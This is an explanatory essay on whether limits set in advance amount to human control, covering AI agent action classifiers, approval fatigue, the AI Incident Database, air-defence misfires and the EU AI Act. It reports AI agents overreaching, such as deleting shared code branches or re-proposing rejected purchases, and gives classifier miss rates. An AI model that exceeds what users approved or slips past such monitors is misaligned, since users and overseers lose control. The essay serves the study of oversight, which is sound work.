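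It checks actions in two stages to balance needless blocks against misses. A quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. A slower second check of the flagged actions reduced needless blocks to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. Because the test included only 52 overreaching actions, the true miss rate after both checks could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 per cent.

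In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may mean only the versions of the code on their own computer, while the agent tries to delete the shared ones as well. Anthropic therefore advises against replacing careful human review with the classifier for important infrastructure.

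When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and may try something safer, so a needless block usually means one more attempt rather than a failed task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user how to proceed. If no user is present, it ends the session.

### Comparison with a brake

AEB relies on the formula for stopping distance, a physical model that engineers can test on a track. No comparable formula predicts what a computer command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that runs a set-up script. The command looks routine, but its effect depends entirely on what the script contains. Software can read the script first, but the script may call other programs or computers that the software cannot inspect.

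A car also has a measurable distance to the obstacle. An agent's spending has a similar measure, the money left under its cap, but many other harms do not. If an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong address, no harm occurs before the message leaves, and afterwards the harm may be complete. A control barrier function can gradually reduce a car's acceleration as the margin shrinks, but a monitor can only let an agent's message through, block it or refer it to a person.

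The third difference is the fallback. A stationary car is usually safe, but an agent that stops may leave a task half done. Suppose the cafés' agent cancels the old milk contract to change suppliers and is automatically paused before it signs the new one. The cafés then have no milk, even though every limit worked as intended. Designers can reduce this problem by making the agent sign the new contract before it cancels the old one, but to choose a safe order they must first consider where the task might stop.

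Gardhouse and colleagues make two objections to emergency controls for agents. A switch that shuts a system down after certain events requires someone to specify those events in advance, which is often impossible when the agent works in new situations. A *rollback*, which returns a system to an earlier state, requires a clearly defined safe state, and an agent's irreversible actions may make it impossible to return to that state.

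The first objection is weaker where designers can find a general quantity that applies to cases they did not foresee. The designers of Auto GCAS did not foresee the student's dive over Arizona, and they did not need to, because they had found that the distance between the predicted path and the ground also applies to dives nobody has listed. The objection is strong for an agent whose task has no such quantity.

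A preset limit could depend on whether the agent can still finish its task with the resources it has left. Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested this idea on simulated cars in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. Each car had to pass certain checkpoints and reach a goal without entering restricted areas or running out of fuel. They inserted faulty high-level commands, such as skipping a checkpoint, that did not necessarily cause a collision. They ran 108 simulations with each kind of monitor.

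| Monitor | Fault detection rate | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% |
| Simplex monitor for driving safety | 0% | 44% |
| Monitor that checks the mission's current state | 41% | 44% |
| Monitor that predicts whether the mission can still succeed | 59% | 73% |

The monitor that checked only the current state detected many faults but often intervened too late for the car to complete its mission. The predictive monitor tested each command before the car carried it out, and replaced bad ones with a manoeuvre that slowed the car and kept it in its lane. The two monitors differ in the same way as the constraint set and the safe set in the example of the vehicle and the wall.

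A similar rule could have saved the cafés' milk order. It would allow a purchase only if

money spent + orders outstanding + new order + cost of what the cafés still need today ≤ £2,000

The cups brought the day's total to £1,780. With £180 reserved for milk, the software would have allowed two boxes of sugar and blocked the third. It would still have allowed the £1,440 of unwanted cups, because enough money remained for everything on the list.

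Tsai and Hariri's results come from simulation, and even with the best monitor, more than a quarter of the missions were incomplete. Their method also requires someone to write the task down as a list of places, prohibitions and a budget, which may be possible for a week's purchasing for five cafés but not for a request to "make the website better".

The software running an AI agent can hold a command for an hour while a person decides whether to allow it, and in office work the delay often does no harm. That person can therefore have much more time to judge a single action than a driver or pilot has. How well they use that time depends on how many requests arrive.

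### How people respond to approval requests

Users of Claude Code accept nearly all of its permission requests. Anthropic first reported an approval rate of 93 per cent, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97 per cent. The high rate alone does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents before starting work, so they do not simply agree to everything.

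Anthropic paid for a study of whether professional testers notice dangerous requests, and 1,053 took part. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study, without knowing which behaviour the researchers were measuring. In each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The auto-mode classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

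Anthropic has a stake in these results because it was replacing permission requests with its own classifier. The testers also weren't risking their own code, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. But the drop over a session resembles what Mackworth found with his watchers in the 1940s and suggests that each extra request makes the others less useful.

Programmers' own accounts support this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The share was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code and 67 per cent among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who review code carefully therefore don't necessarily check the actions that produced it,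 and those actions can cause damage that never appears in the code.

Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to say they often approved actions without close review (70 per cent, compared with 43 per cent of other developers). Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers were volunteers describing their own habits, so the survey cannot show what caused the difference or how often the approvals did harm.

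Some permission requests also give people too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports about agents and files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let every action through automatically. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people can intervene only if they understand that action is needed and have the means to take it. A permission request gives people a way to intervene, but often doesn't help them understand whether they need to.

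People who tire of approval requests tend to loosen the limits. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code's users have at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because users may just be tired. They also recommend letting users reject a whole approach, so that an agent does not propose the same idea again in another form, as the purchasing agent did with the cups.

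Writing rules beforehand does not guarantee better control of an AI agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, some of which went too far. One group approved actions individually, while another first wrote four rules that determined which actions needed approval. In the initial sample of 94 people, the rule writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the true difference could be anywhere from 10 to 40 points.

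Rule-writers approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions that their rules referred to them, compared with 40 per cent in the other group. The two groups did not see the same actions, so the rules may not have caused this difference. The experiment is still a reason for caution about limits that users write for themselves. Users who write four rules before a day's work do not test them the way engineers test the settings of AEB or Auto GCAS, on thousands of cases before anyone relies on them.

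Approval seems to work better when requests are rare and show something concrete. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line lists of changes were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. The other limits can make requests rarer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code made 84 per cent fewer permission requests when it could act freely inside a sandbox, though this freedom is safe only if somebody has configured the sandbox correctly. The cafés' manager received one request all day, about the subscription, and had time to read it.

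### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez looked for evidence of stops in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI. He excluded incidents in which AI was only incidental, which reduced his set from 1,400 to 1,213. In 972 of these, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as a stop.

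| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by the company or another private organisation | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic stop built into the system | 32 |

The figure of 80 per cent is not a failure rate for automatic stops, because people are unlikely to report an incident when a stop works so well that nothing happens. The database includes near harms but does not label them, so nobody can count them. Many of its entries also concern faked images or false information, for which a built-in stop is harder to imagine than for a moving vehicle.

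Two language models from rival companies, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents independently. They agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91 per cent of cases, on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent, and on whether a stop would have been feasible in 60 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. These values are low partly because kappa tends to understate agreement when most cases fall into one category.

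Perez settled the disagreements using rules he had fixed before applying them to the whole collection, and he decided the cases involving agents or physical harm himself. He also re-examined 24 cases on which the models had agreed and changed 5. He had chosen difficult cases, so the overall error rate is probably lower than one in five, but the check shows that two models can make the same mistake.

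About 10 per cent of the incidents involved systems that Perez counts as agents because they pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. This group includes self-driving cars and patrol robots but not automatic emergency braking, which only reacts to a momentary danger. Something stopped the system in 32 per cent of the incidents with agents, compared with 18 per cent of those with the least autonomous systems. This comparison is uncertain because the models' labels for how autonomous a system was were less consistent with one another than their labels for what had stopped it.

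Perez also examined cases where a stop would have been possible but did not exist. For most systems, he concluded that the technology existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require its use. For agents, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Only 6 of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles and robots, so the incidents provide very little evidence about the kind of limits the cafés used.

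## Whether limits set in advance amount to human control

People who defend preset limits usually say that humans remain in control because they made the decision earlier. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person chose the machine's operating limits.
2. That person understood their likely effects.
3. That person could have chosen differently.
4. The machine kept within the limits.
5. Therefore, that person controlled the outcome.

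The Arizona rescue fits this description well. Engineers could have chosen another manoeuvre, but they chose the 5 g pull-up and tested it for years, and the aircraft flew it as designed. The argument is less convincing for several of the accidents.

### Testing the argument

Designers, regulators, employers and operators often each set some of the limits, so no single person chose them all. A group can control something together, but somebody has to consider how its choices combine. Before the Washington collision, engineers had deliberately set the TCAS altitude limits and the FAA had deliberately published the helicopter route, but nobody had chosen to leave crossing aircraft without resolution advisories.

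The people who set a limit cannot foresee every event it will apply to, but they can understand its effects without doing so. A doctor who prescribes a drug can understand that it harms one patient in 10,000 without knowing which one. Similarly, a designer should know roughly how often, and in what circumstances, a trigger condition will cause nuisance or missed interventions. Boeing did not know this about MCAS, because it had not tested pilots' responses under realistic conditions.

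Designers can nearly always choose differently or decline to sell the machine, but the people subject to the limits often have no choice. The passengers on Qantas flight 72 had no say in the aircraft's hard limits, and the captain could not cancel those limits when they pushed the nose down. If these limits are a form of human control, the control belongs to Airbus and its regulators rather than to the people on board.

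Even a machine that stays within its limits can do harm. The cafés' purchasing agent, for example, did not break any rules when it ordered the wrong coffee.

The conclusion also claims more than the premises support. Someone who sets a machine's limits controls which outcomes are possible, but not which of them occurs. A dog owner with a five-metre lead, for example, controls how far the dog can go, but not whom it bites within that distance. This hardly matters if every possible outcome is acceptable, as when ETCS stops a train too early and makes it late, but it matters a great deal if the machine could kill the wrong person.

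### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase *meaningful human control* in 2013, in the debate about weapons that choose their own targets. Many governments adopted the phrase without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed an influential definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a person present is not enough, since the person may only be pressing a button by reflex when a light comes on.

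The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. They argue that the process leading to an action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. A severe phobia can prevent this response to reasons, for example by keeping someone indoors when they have a strong reason to go out and help a neighbour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and adapt the theory into two conditions for human control.

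The first is *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A system that gets the right result meets this condition only if it would have behaved differently had the facts or the reasons been different. Their example is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf pictures in its training data had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to recognise the snow. It gave good results, but it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

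The second condition is *tracing*. The outcome must be traceable to at least one person who designed or used the system. That person must have been able to understand what the system can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects, but need not be able to act at the critical moment. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but is responsible because they earlier decided to drink and drive. Likewise, pilots should check before a flight whether their collision-avoidance system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who neglects this check and is then locked into the system's behaviour shares responsibility for a collision. If the designers made the check impossible, responsibility traces back to them.

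This account supports counting preset limits as human control, because neither of its conditions requires a person to decide shortly before the machine acts. The reasons that a system tracks can be those of its designers or of legislators, so an aircraft can be under meaningful human control while its pilot is unconscious.

Some scholars disagree, at least about weapons. Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro hold that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens, while Mark Roorda argues that careful planning under NATO's targeting procedures can be enough. Whether an earlier decision remains valid depends largely on what can change before the action. The terrain in Arizona did not change after engineers mapped it, so a decision made years earlier was still sound. But a vehicle that was a lawful target may be carrying children ten minutes later, and a weapon that cannot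 detect the change may then act on an outdated decision.

The definition does not specify how reliably a system must track reasons, and people may disagree about which reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can serve bad ends.

### Air-defence weapons

Unnecessary braking or pulling up is usually harmless, but an air-defence weapon intervenes by firing, and it may kill innocent people if its target is not an attacking missile or aircraft. Holding fire can also be deadly. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, while the ship's automatic gun was on standby. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that it had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people aboard.

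The threshold rule shows why no single setting suits every situation. Suppose that only deaths matter, and that failing to stop a missile would kill 37 people, as it did on the Stark. If the object on the radar is either a missile or a friendly jet with a crew of two, the ship should fire when the probability of a missile exceeds 2/(2 + 37), or about 5 per cent. If the object is either a missile or an airliner with 290 people aboard, the threshold is 290/(290 + 37), or about 89 per cent.

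People made the decisions on both ships. The US Navy's inquiry into the airliner found that the cruiser's computers had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported it was descending towards them. Requiring a person to approve each shot therefore does not guarantee a better decision.

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, it fires at any object whose speed, distance and course meet preset conditions. It is effective to about 1.5 kilometres, and a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in five seconds. The gun has less than five seconds to act, because it must destroy the missile several hundred metres away, as the fragments keep flying towards the ship. The crew cannot approve each shot in that time, so their main decision is when to switch on automatic mode.

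The preset conditions for firing describe how an object moves, not what it is or what lies behind it. In February 1991 the Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse an incoming missile. Four of the rounds hit the Missouri.

*Aegis*, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, covers a much larger area and gives the captain more choice. Before a possible attack, the captain approves rules called *doctrine statements*. These combine conditions such as a target's speed, altitude, direction and response to an *IFF* (identification friend or foe) signal, a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer with a code. The captain also decides how much the system may do when a target meets the conditions. In the most automatic setting, it fires unless someone stops it. The captain can allow this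 setting in a battle and forbid it near an airline route.

Patriot is a ground-based missile system that defends against aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies objects by features such as speed, height and flight path. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to order each launch, while in automatic mode the system launches unless an operator stops it. Commanders add rules about which kinds of target a crew may engage and which corridors friendly aircraft will use.

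### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On the night of 22 March, one battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004.

The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria for this class were very broad because they had to cover many missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's descent towards its base met them. The aircraft did not answer the IFF challenge, probably because its equipment had failed. The crew had only a limited picture of the air traffic because the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

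The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence. The board found that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not prepared them to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. A person made the final decision but, as on the Cambrian line, the information came from the same computer that had made the error.

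On 2 April a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. An inquiry by US Central Command found that the system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, describes the launch in his book *Army of None* (2018). An officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready without intending to fire. The system was in automatic mode and still had the supposed missile on its radar, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

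In a review summary published in 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic because its designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If a system misclassified just one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false targets for nine real ones. The board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more control. It also noted that the identification friend-or-foe (IFF) equipment had performed poorly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

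The premises of the advance-choice argument are partly true in the Tornado case. People chose the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, they could have chosen narrower ones, and the computer applied them as written. But the system did not meet the tracking condition. Its commanders wanted to destroy missiles that were attacking them, but it responded to a flight path that friendly aircraft could also follow, just as the image classifier responded to snow. It is also unclear whether anyone had understood how the criteria would work in airspace full of friendly aircraft. The people who wrote the criteria controlled what the computer could treat as a missile, but they had not meant to include a Tornado coming in to land.

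### Who takes the blame

The people who set the limits are often far away when something goes wrong, while the operator is present. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in a 2019 article that the nearest operator therefore tends to take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. She calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, it protects the technology and its makers at the operator's expense. Chiodo and colleagues add that blaming the operator can keep a faulty system in use.

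An experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) supports part of Elish's claim. They asked people to judge crashes in which a driver and an automated car shared control. When only one had made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one, but when both had, people blamed the driver more than the car.

One reply to Elish is that some operators are at fault. The Tempe operator had been streaming television instead of watching the road. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors brought no charges against Uber. Her conduct and Uber's design decisions both contributed to the death, so she may deserve some of the blame, but not all of it.

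Another reply is that courts and investigators sometimes blame people senior to the operator. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company in 2007, three of them managers. In other cases, nobody is held responsible. The only individual whom American prosecutors charged over the 737 MAX crashes was a Boeing pilot who had dealt with regulators, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Elish's evidence consists of case studies, which show that operators can become crumple zones but not how often they do.

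Preset limits could make responsibility clearer. If a machine follows a written rule and records were kept, investigators can find out who approved the rule and what they knew. This becomes harder if a company also gives an operator a one-second veto and treats silence as consent. Chiodo and colleagues argue that when a person works with an AI system, making the arrangement easier to explain makes it harder to establish who is responsible for the result. A fixed rule is easy to explain, but that does not settle whether its designers, the company that uses the machine or the operator should answer for the harm.

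### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes its central requirement, that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgment by deciding where, when and under what rules to use the weapon, so a person does not have to approve each shot.

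The 2023 text relies heavily on preset limits. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before the military develops it and again before it enters service.

Supervised defensive weapons are exempt from this senior review if an operator can monitor and stop them and they target only objects, not people. They must also be defending a crewed base, vehicle or ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The 2023 revision extended the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Exempt weapons must still pass tests and comply with the law of war.

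The exemption makes sense for a gun with five seconds to stop a missile, because requiring approval for each shot would make the gun useless. The defenders have a strong interest in setting the limits well, since they are in danger themselves. But the restriction to objects would not have protected the Tornado, because an aircraft counts as an object even when it has a crew. The value of supervision also depends on what an operator can detect and stop in time.

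On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The update may change or remove the 2023 exemption. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that systems in the field must be steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability.

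In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees this policy as more cautious, while the privacy group EPIC argues the opposite in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum supports both readings because it calls for both faster adoption of AI and respect for the chain of command.

Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The doctrine states that people currently initiate actions, but it also describes future systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor the AI. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine and the official's response can both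 be true, because the official was describing current practice rather than the future possibility.

### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called in 2021 for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. It would ban weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons that target people. For all others, it proposed four kinds of restriction:

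- Weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles.
- Limits on time, area and scale should let the user judge the effects of a particular attack.
- Users should not operate the weapons where there are civilians or civilian objects.
- A person should supervise the weapon and be able to intervene and switch it off in time.

The first three are operating limits, so the ICRC accepts that limits set in advance can provide much of the human control, but not that they can completely replace supervision. A Phalanx gun on a warship in the open sea could probably meet all four, while a Patriot battery near a busy air route would have difficulty meeting the third.

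Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons. These talks work by consensus, so one state can block a result. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The vote shows wide interest in the subject but not agreement on a treaty.

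Austria and many other countries want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Russia considers existing law sufficient. The United States has preferred the phrase "appropriate human judgment" to "meaningful human control", arguing that a machine can sometimes carry out a commander's intentions more accurately than a person guiding it by hand. This is close to the argument from advance choice. In a 2022 paper, China described unacceptable weapons as, among other things, impossible to stop once started, so a weapon with a working off switch might not qualify.

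### What the EU's AI Act requires

Civilian law is more specific about stopping. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of *high-risk* systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire, to design them so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to intervene or to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure "that allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state". National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

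The Act does not cover military systems. It also leaves most requirements for cars, trains and aircraft to the laws for those industries, so AEB and ETCS will not have to comply with Article 14 directly. Article 14 matters more for AI agents, but only when they do work that the Act treats as high-risk.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action. Recital 73, an explanatory passage, mentions built-in constraints that the system cannot override, and the cafés' spending cap fits that description well. Recitals help courts interpret the law but do not create duties by themselves. The table shows how far preset limits could help with the main duties.

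| Duty | What preset limits can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Let the overseer stop the system in a safe state | Provide a tested fallback | Decide when to use the stop |
| Let the overseer reject or reverse a result | Hold back irreversible actions | Judge the result |
| Help the overseer understand what the system can and cannot do | State plainly what it may not do | Learn how it fails within those limits |
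| Make the overseer aware of automation bias | Reduce the number of requests to review | Take part in training and check results independently |
| Suspend use if the system presents a risk | Pause the system when a measured value crosses a threshold | Recognise risks that no threshold covers |

The fallback may be the most useful contribution, because the Act does not define a safe state. If a machine must act within two seconds, a stop button can prevent the next harmful action but not the current one. Designers therefore have to use the preset limits to make the current action safe, and the button to stop later ones.

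An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written when the Act was still a proposal, objected that the Act assumed human oversight would work in practice. Its author had run an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore an algorithm's bad recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked. The article proposed randomised trials to find out whether people can oversee each high-risk system. Such trials could also compare preset limits with human review, so that neither is assumed to be effective.

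### Laws on stopping AI elsewhere

Perez found binding stopping duties in seven instruments: the EU's AI Act, a California law on labelling AI content, two Chinese regulations, two Korean laws and a Vietnamese law. Only the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system while it is running. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or withdrawing permission to use it.

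The laws also differ in who may stop a system. Korea lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Vietnam requires developers and providers to correct, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and its authorities can also order a suspension. In the EU, the overseer can press the stop button and the company using the system must suspend it if it presents a risk, but no public authority may press the button.

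Preset limits can only partly satisfy duties of this kind. An automatic pause could carry out the suspension that Vietnamese law requires, and do so faster than a company's staff. But a company must also be able to obey an order it did not anticipate, so it needs a stop that works even when none of its own trigger conditions have been met.

A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have gone further by requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to write down in advance when they would shut a model down. Developers would also have had to consider whether the shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. These requirements would have brought the law closer to how engineers design an emergency brake, where they specify what triggers the brake and assess what harm the stop itself could do.

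Legal responsibility for a system can pass away from the people best able to stop it. Under the EU Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes over the original supplier's duties. The original supplier must give the new supplier information and reasonable technical access, mainly to help it show that the system complies with the Act. Perez points out that if the original supplier still runs the underlying model, the duty to act may have passed to a company that is less able to stop the system.
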